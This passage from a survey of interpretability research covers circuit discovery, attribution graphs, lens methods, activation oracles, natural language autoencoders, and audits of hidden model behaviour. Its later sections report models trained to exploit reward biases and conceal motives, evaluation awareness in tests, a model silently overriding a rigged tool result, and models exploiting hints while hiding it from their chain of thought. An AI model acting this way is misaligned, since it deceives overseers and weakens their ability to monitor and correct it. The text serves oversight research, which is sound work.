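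At the time, Wang and colleagues knew of no larger attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. They judged their circuit by three criteria: whether it performs the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), whether it includes everything the model uses for the task (completeness), and whether it needs all its parts (minimality). The results supported the circuit but also pointed to gaps. Completeness is hard to establish because the backup heads look idle in a normal run but can replace a main head when it is disabled. The output may then barely change, which makes the main head look unimportant.

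### Automating the search

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a method called ACDC. It treats the model as components joined by *edges*, which carry one component's output to a later one. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges. ACDC works backwards from the output, one edge at a time. It replaces the edge's value with the corrupted value, measures how much the model's predictions change, and permanently removes the edge if the change is below a threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit.

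Testing edges one at a time is slow. *Attribution patching* estimates the effect of every patch at once from gradients:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the logit difference

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores edges using only two forward passes and one backward pass, then keeps those with the highest scores.

The estimate can be poor where the model's response is nonlinear. In the function used earlier, 1 − max(0, 1 − x), patching x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 0 gives an estimate of 2 and the gradient at 2 gives an estimate of 0. A later version, EAP-IG, uses the idea behind integrated gradients and averages the gradient over several points in between.

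### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLP layers each do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of them can only be a coarse explanation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion to the Dallas study, built circuits from features instead. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

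aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗhₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here hₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ contains the feature activations, ŷₗ approximates the MLP's output, and the E's and D's are learned weight matrices. As with an SAE, training penalises both errors in ŷₗ and feature activity.

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP layers produces a replacement model. In an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. That is too unreliable for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back as fixed corrections. They also hold the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the direct influence of one feature on another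 becomes a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", it contributes 1. If a "capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, it contributes 1.2. An *attribution graph* shows the features as nodes and these influences as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by only 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

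The corrections guarantee an exact match whatever the transcoder has learned, so the match does not show that the graph's steps are the model's steps. A graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers test by intervening in the original model.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that computes its last digit. The last-digit path includes a "lookup" step, a feature that activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and promotes sums ending in 5.

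Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this step. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's input is the sum of one quantity that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. Suppose a single feature detected every sum of 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for those two problems have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If both of the first two inputs are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore has to recognise particular combinations first and merge them later.

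When the team suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate but weaker evidence for the exact account of how the model computes the last digit.

Addition is unusually easy to check, because the team could chart each feature's activation on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The charts showed that several labels were wrong. The researchers had labeled the lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, based only on text examples. They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusals, where no such chart is possible.

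### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave the same model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

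Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a line ending in "habit". Suppressing them at other positions did not change the final word. The features also influenced earlier words in the line, including "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. When the team activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

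This is strong evidence that the model sometimes chooses a line's final word in advance and writes the line to end on it. It is less clear how often it does this, because the team found such features in only about half of the poems it examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

### What attribution graphs leave out

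These are two of the successes. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. One reason is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not why the model attended to that mention. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but leaves out the step that identified 1945 as correct.

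Transcoder errors can also hide the important steps. One prompt disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were uninterpretable error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also show only active features, so they can miss the cause when a model gives an answer because something kept a feature inactive.

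A cross-layer transcoder can leave out real steps. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer showed Copenhagen features activating one another in a seven-step chain. The cross-layer version combined these features in the first layer. This is easier to read but hides any back-and-forth interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features in the original model.

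To test the graphs more systematically, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. Long chains of steps therefore deserve less trust than short ones, unless interventions in the original model confirm them.

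### Pruning and labelling the graphs by machine

Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Several groups have built their own versions, according to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts the graphs. Labelling every feature still takes a lot of resources, so Chen, He and Mesgarani propose in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (2026) first choosing the features that matter for a behaviour, then labelling only those.

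Their method ranks features by an estimate like the one in attribution patching. It then reconsiders features just below the cutoff, because some matter only in combination:

synergy = effect of both features − effect of the first alone − effect of the second alone

If two features each raise the score by 0.1 alone but by 1 together, their synergy is 0.8. On the indirect-object task, 50 features chosen this way preserved the model's predictions about as well as 75 chosen by simpler methods, so there are a third fewer features to label. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, the 50 features recovered only about 30% of the logit difference on average, and 200 recovered about 43%, calculated with the same formula as the patching score.

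In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the grouping and labelling as well. They use ordinary MLP neurons, having found earlier that neuron circuits can be about as sparse as SAE circuits. For each neuron, their program calculates which input words activated it and which output words it promoted. The program groups neurons with similar profiles, and a language model writes a label for each group. Another model then predicts the group's profile from the label, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real profiles.

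On prompts like the Dallas example, the program found groups similar to those people had found, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For the inputs, machine labels scored 0.774 on average and human labels scored 0.779. For the outputs, machine labels averaged 0.812 and human labels 0.648. The comparison somewhat favours the machine, because the program wrote several labels for each group and kept the one that scored best. People still choose the number of groups.

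### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Researchers often write about *the* circuit for a task, and Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested whether there is only one. They gave every edge in GPT-2 a trainable switch that made the edge carry zeros when off. They trained the switches to solve the indirect-object task with as few edges as possible, counting an answer as correct if the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name. They then repeated the training with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit.

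| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. After 20 searches, just 11 edges appeared in all the circuits. The researchers found similarly low overlap on eight other tasks.

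The paper attributes the result to the way a transformer adds up contributions. If four edges contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the right answer, the first and last together give the same total as the middle two. With thousands of edges, a vast number of combinations give nearly the same total, and a circuit gets the right answer as long as its total favours the right name. The paper proves a version of this argument under simplifying assumptions.

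Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model contains several working mechanisms at once, unlike the backup heads, which become active only after damage. Their figures give some reason to doubt this. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about as good as guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are vital, or B works only when most of the network is switched off. Training thousands of switches also carries the risk that Hewitt and Liang identified with powerful probes. The search may solve part of the task itself, by assembling a solution from parts that the model does not normally use in that way.

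The same study found a circuit of only three edges, which run from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output. On its own, the circuit was right 86.7% of the time. Removing any one edge from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two cut it to about 31%.

Whether the model needs these edges also depends on how a researcher defines the task. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52.3%. When the search had to work without them, it found no circuit for the whole task with accuracy above 80%. Still without these edges, it found good circuits when the researchers separated prompts that begin "Mary and John" from those that begin "John and Mary", with John as the giver in both.

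Circuits from other search methods also vary for reasons unrelated to the task. When the researchers changed the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer, the resulting circuits shared 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one of them. EAP found different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed. A stricter goal made the circuits found by a method called Edge Pruning more similar. The least similar pair overlapped by 6.4% when the circuits only had to solve the task, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

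### Three explanations of one small network

Rival explanations are a problem even for networks small enough to test on every possible input. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, called permutations, and applying one permutation after another always gives a third. Several teams trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the third from the first two.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, a grid of numbers. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation, which the output layer then recognises. This theory accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the parts that were essential under the theory destroyed the network's performance, which did not suffer and often improved when they removed the parts classed as noise.

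Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that a neuron's input from each permutation was nearly constant across whole families of permutations. In a typical neuron, the two inputs cancel when the combined permutation belongs to a certain family, such as the permutations that send object 1 to position 5. The network can then identify the combined permutation from the families that do and do not contain it. The results of their interventions were consistent with this account, but they warned that it is very hard to be confident of conclusions even in such a simple setting.

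In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. The first team treated the nonlinear step as a black box. The second left many of the weights undetermined and did not mention the biases. In the unified account, the network's weights define a small set of points in space, and the matrices from the first team's explanation swap these points around. All permutations that send a given point to the same place have the same effect on a neuron, which produces the families in the second team's explanation.

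To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues build an idealised network that follows it exactly. For each input, they calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network, and how much that lead could differ in the real one. If the lead is 3 and the difference is at most 2, the real network must also be right, but if the difference could be 4, the test is inconclusive for that input. The share of inputs that pass is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy. A good explanation should give a high minimum that is quicker to compute than running the real network on every input.

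The third explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. A proof built from the families alone guaranteed 0% for all of them. For about half the networks, the third explanation also guaranteed nothing, and many of these turned out to have a structure that did not fit it. The test therefore showed that this explanation is also incomplete and identified networks it does not fit.

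The team also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the families explanation could not fit, and the results went in the same direction as before. A wrong result can refute an explanation, but an expected result is weaker evidence for it because a different explanation may predict the same result.

### Why a sufficient circuit may be incomplete

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour on every test prompt and still leave out much of what the model does. Test prompts usually follow a few templates, so testing on them misses components that the model uses only for other sentences.

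The size of a circuit also depends on the values that replace the missing parts. ACDC's circuits for the indirect-object task averaged 353 edges when those values came from a corrupted prompt and 2,195 when they were zeros. Values from a corrupted prompt still carry everything it has in common with the original, such as the presence of two people, so a small circuit can depend on components it does not include.

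Researchers have responded with harder tests. To check completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results, which can expose backup heads missing from the circuit. Setting removed edges to zero tests whether a circuit works on its own, but it also puts the remaining parts in conditions that don't occur in normal use. Searching for alternative circuits shows how strongly the evidence favours the first one. Benchmarks that score a method by whether it recovers a known circuit are less useful for this problem because they assume a single right answer.

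Chen, Jin and colleagues recommend claiming only that a circuit is one of several valid accounts of how a model can perform a task. How much the existence of other circuits matters depends on the purpose. To show that a model used "Texas" to reach "Austin", researchers need only evidence that changing this step changes the answer. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs much more evidence, because disabling one circuit may leave another that still works.

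## Can a model's internal state be put into words?

Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs require someone to work out what each feature means, and the labels may be wrong. Several newer methods produce words directly. Lens methods turn an activation into a ranked list of tokens with a few matrix multiplications. Other methods train a language model to describe the activation in sentences, which are easier to read than a list of tokens but much harder to check.

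### Reading an activation as tokens

The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the calculation that normally turns a transformer's final vector into token probabilities and applies it to the vector h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the model's table of output weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The top tokens are what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a given word along the same direction. Suppose an early layer represents "Mars" along (0, 1), and later layers move it to (1, 0), the direction that W maps to "Mars". The logit lens would then wrongly decode the early vector as whichever word the last layer represents along (0, 1).

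The *tuned lens*, from Belrose and colleagues (2023), adds a learned translation for each layer, trained so that the translated vector predicts the model's final output. This training can keep the lens from showing what the model represents at a given layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic paper, found that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and show the final answer.

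The same paper introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which calculates the translation from the model's own gradients:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(layer l, token t)

Jacobian lens(hₗ) = softmax(W × norm(Jₗhₗ))

Each derivative measures how a small change to the vector at layer l would alter the final vector at the same token or a later one. In the "Mars" example, Jₗ would turn (0, 1) into (1, 0). The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts, so it reflects what a direction generally makes the model likely to say rather than its effect in one sentence.

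In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". In another test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". This change in the answer is partly built into the method, because the lens defines its directions by their effect on outputs.

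In a further experiment, the researchers split each concept's representation into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The lens therefore seems to find what the model can report, which is a small part of what it represents. The model may still be using a concept that is missing from the readout.

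The basic Jacobian lens also covers only single tokens, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the single-token limit by deriving a direction from a whole phrase. *R-lens* reduces the noise by replacing ordinary gradients with rules from relevance propagation. On a question about the country where sushi originated, R-lens first showed "Japan" at layer 2, and the Jacobian lens first showed it at layer 14. R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, which adopts the same rules. It also groups similar activations, calculates a separate translation for each group, and combines the translations with learned weights that mostly discard the bad ones. The basic lens may not work on every model, since a post titled *J-Lens* reports a failed replication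 on GPT-2.

### Asking a language model about an activation

A list of tokens cannot express a statement such as "the user is probably a doctor". Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) gets longer descriptions by inserting an activation into a new prompt. The prompt might list several names, each with a short description, and end with a placeholder. The researcher replaces the placeholder's activation with the one under study, and the model continues the pattern by describing what that activation represents. This needs no training, but it works only if the model can interpret an activation in an unfamiliar position.

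Training improves on this considerably. In *LatentQA*, Pan and colleagues trained a decoder model to answer open questions about activations. They needed examples with known answers, so they took activations from conversations where an earlier instruction had determined the assistant's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues added other training tasks, including classification and reconstructing nearby text, and called the result an *activation oracle*, which is a copy of the model under study fine-tuned to take an activation and a question as input.

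Oracles can detect some behaviours well. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), one oracle averaged an AUROC of 0.849 across five tests, including tests for flattery and exploiting flaws in a reward. They are less reliable on open-ended questions. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) tested four oracles, which were right on 17% to 65% of samples, with no reliable signal of when to trust them.

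The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. For this reason, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked its oracle whether a model was "in evaluation or in deployment", then asked again with the options reversed and averaged the results. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that an oracle may recover the input text from the activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Their improved training made oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

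### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question, and an auditor may not know what to ask. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method that needs neither questions nor labelled answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder with a passage of text in place of the list of active items. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

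- The *verbaliser* receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs, z.
- The *reconstructor* reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.

Training minimises the average of |h − ĥ|². The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because its output is a choice of words. The verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more probable. A penalty keeps its writing close to its starting style.

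An untrained copy produces nonsense when given an activation as a token. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then first trained both parts on these descriptions. In some early runs without this step, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

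FVE = 1 − (average |h − ĥ|²) / (average |h − mean activation|²)

If guessing the mean activation gives an average error of 1 and the NLA gives 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The first stage of training typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Do the explanations carry real information?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on a classification task. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores can be used to track an NLA's progress but not to show that an NLA is needed.

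The two parts might also have developed a code that people cannot read. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the explanations describe something that affects the output. They reused the couplet about the carrot, this time with Opus 4.6, and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. In the explanation, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The edit changed the rhyme about half the time.

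However, adding a "mouse" direction might only make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number but told it that even numbers earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced a direction that made odd answers much more common, even though the edit named no number. This is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model used, but the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

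### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, explanations mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the prompt's only obvious cue. The team suspected faulty training examples and found some with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. This is the most convincing of the case studies because the explanations led to a fact that the team could check independently.

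In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem.

The audit also looked for *evaluation awareness*, where a model represents its situation as a test. This matters because a model may behave better in tests than in real use. For each transcript, the team took explanations at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any explanation referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding met this criterion, although the model itself never mentioned a test in them. The rate was 26%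 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

Nobody can observe the model's "true" awareness, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they tried. These results support comparisons between conditions but not the absolute percentages, which depend on the choice of 50 tokens. In a scenario that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, measured awareness was lower than the awareness the model expressed openly.

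### An auditing game

For a more demanding test, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind dozens of the resulting habits. With an NLA and no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without an NLA, even when it had other interpretability tools.

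This is an improvement, but more than four in five audits still failed. Earlier work had also shown the researchers which layer represents the hidden motive, an advantage most auditors would lack. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive. The researchers had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rules treated unfairly. This change makes the results hard to compare with earlier audits.

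### Why a good reconstruction can come from false sentences

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that reconstruction tests whether a verbaliser's text *identifies* the activation. A false description can do that as well as a true one. For example, if a verbaliser wrote "baking" for every activation about dogs and "dogs" for every activation about baking, a reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap and rebuild every activation correctly, even though every explanation was false.

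Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, came close to building such a system. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the descriptions used in the first stage. One set was normal, and for the other they instructed Claude to make every statement false.

| First-stage descriptions | Final FVE | Claims judged true at the end |
|---|---|---|
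| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Part of the reason may be that explanations end with a quote of the last token, which was usually correct even in the false descriptions. An NLA trained only on these final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. Reinforcement learning removed useless content, such as a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage that the researchers had added to every description. But it also lowered the share of true claims in the normal NLA from 21% to 7.6%.

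NLAs for larger models make correct claims more often. Zhang and Turner report that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Its FVE was only 0.61, so the smaller model's NLA had the better reconstruction but made correct claims less often.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The original text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations. One explanation contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", when the text gave the performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. In the researchers' own training runs, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente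 and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in Claude's NLAs, so the increase may depend on the model or on how the claims were counted.

These figures measure agreement with the input text, not with the model's internal state. An explanation that mentions a rabbit before the word appears could count as unsupported even if the model has already selected it as the rhyme. Invented names and quotations are still errors, and claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about its input.

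Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting themes over details, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming important findings by other methods. Lek and colleagues changed the reward so that their version, Flow-NLA, scores an explanation by how much it helps remove noise from an activation. Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but its reward still does not measure whether a sentence is true.

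### Do these tools help an auditor?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone.

Activation oracles improved on this for 8 of the 14 behaviours. Their best case was a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle and 1 of 16 without, but it found it in 15 of 16 with a tool that only generated varied prompts and supplied the opening words of each reply. That tool needed no access to activations, and neither did the best tool overall, which reached 58.0%.

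Results also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. The five white-box tools, including oracles, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned it from documents describing it, but the rate stayed at about 34% for models that had learned it from example conversations. When models had been trained more strongly not to confess, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion, or followed false leads from noisy tools.

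*AuditBench* did not include NLAs, so it does not contradict the auditing game's result. It does show that a tool can outperform conversation alone and still do worse than better prompting, a comparison the auditing game did not make.

### The chain of thought as an explanation

Many language models write out a chain of thought before answering. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can affect the answer, because the model takes it as input when producing each later token. It may still leave out what determined the answer.

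In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models mention hints that change their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours one option, and looked at cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where following hints to wrong answers earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

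These results show that the chain of thought cannot be treated as a complete account of a model's reasoning. They are weaker evidence against using it to monitor models, because a model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning, whereas a harder task may force it to write down intermediate steps that a monitor could read. Researchers call a chain of thought *monitorable* if a reader can detect the behaviour of interest from it, even if it omits other things.

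That defence works only if models still need the text. According to reports from late 2026, the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning. If this continues, monitors that read only the text will miss more of the reasoning.

Tools that read activations have so far added little to the chain of thought in direct comparisons. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether such tools help predict how a model would respond if its prompt were different. The predictor could consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times before giving a probability. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that activation-based tools gave no insight beyond the chain of thought for this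 kind of prediction.

The same paper also altered a model's activations and traced how the change affected the reasoning that followed. Much of the influence passed through the tokens of the question and through filler words, where someone reading the chain of thought would have no reason to look, rather than through the meaningful words of the response. This influence sometimes changed the final answer.

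## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is right?

Researchers usually cannot check an explanation against a network's true mechanism, because nobody knows it. Sharkey and colleagues describe validation as the third step of reverse engineering, after dividing a network into parts and describing what they do. If a description fails its test, either the description or the division was wrong. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. They use explanations to predict the effects of interventions, try their methods on networks built to contain a known mechanism, repeat the analysis on networks that have learned nothing, and measure whether explanations help an auditor or a user.

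### Predicting what an intervention will do

Barez and colleagues give formulas for two basic tests. In both, S is the set of components an explanation names, and replacing a component means setting its activations to reference values, such as those from a corrupted prompt.

necessity = 1 − (performance with S replaced) / (normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with everything except S replaced) / (normal performance)

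One of the indirect-object circuits that Chen and colleagues found was always right on its own, so its sufficiency is 1. The rest of the model was right 46.2% of the time without it, so its necessity is 0.54. Guessing between two names is right half the time, so a necessity of 0.54 means that the model did no better than chance without the circuit. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing such scores with the effect of replacing the same number of randomly chosen components.

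They also define specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If replacing S lowers the target score by 2 and each of four control scores by 0.5, the total effect is 4 and the specificity is 2/4 = 0.5, so S may perform a function that many tasks need.

None of these scores shows what the components compute. To test that, researchers write their hypothesis as a small program whose variables stand for concepts, and match each variable to some of the network's features. In an *interchange intervention*, they give one variable the value it would have on a different input, and do the same to the matching features in the network. If the outputs of the program and the network still match each other after such swaps, the program is a *causal abstraction* of the network, a simplified account that gets causes and effects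 right.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that adds two-digit numbers by the school method. For 17 + 25, the program carries a 1 and answers 42. For 30 + 47, it carries 0. If it adds 17 and 25 but uses the carry from 30 + 47, it answers 32. A researcher who thinks certain features in a neural network hold the carry can copy their values from the network's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also answer 32. The share of input pairs on which the program and the network agree after such a swap is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

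The pairs have to be chosen so that rival hypotheses predict different outputs. On a multiple-choice question, some features might hold either the position of the right answer or its letter. Suppose the first prompt labels its options A to D, and the second labels them P to S and has the right answer in second place. If the features hold the position, copying them from the second prompt into the first should produce "B". If they hold the letter, it should produce "Q". If both prompts used A to D, both hypotheses would predict "B". Even perfect accuracy supports a claim only about the variable tested, so in the addition example it would not show how the network computed the carry.

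### Planted mechanisms and shared benchmarks

Researchers often test a new method on tasks they chose themselves, which makes methods hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues therefore built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions in four language models. They also trained another model to perform the indirect-object task with a circuit they had specified in advance.

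For the ordinary models, where the right circuit is unknown, the benchmark measures how closely a circuit imitates the whole model:

f = (circuit − empty) / (whole model − empty)

Each term is a logit difference, and "empty" is the model with every component replaced. If the whole model scores 3, the empty one −1 and the circuit 2, then f = 0.75. Each method produces circuits of many sizes, and its final score is roughly the average distance between f and 1 across them. For the planted circuit, the score is the AUROC, which is the chance that a method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it.

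| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

All these figures are for the indirect-object task. Across all the tasks, EAP-IG with averaging over inputs did best. Patching every edge, which measures each effect exactly instead of estimating it, was excellent on GPT-2 but, surprisingly, worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that testing edges one at a time may miss what happens when several change together.

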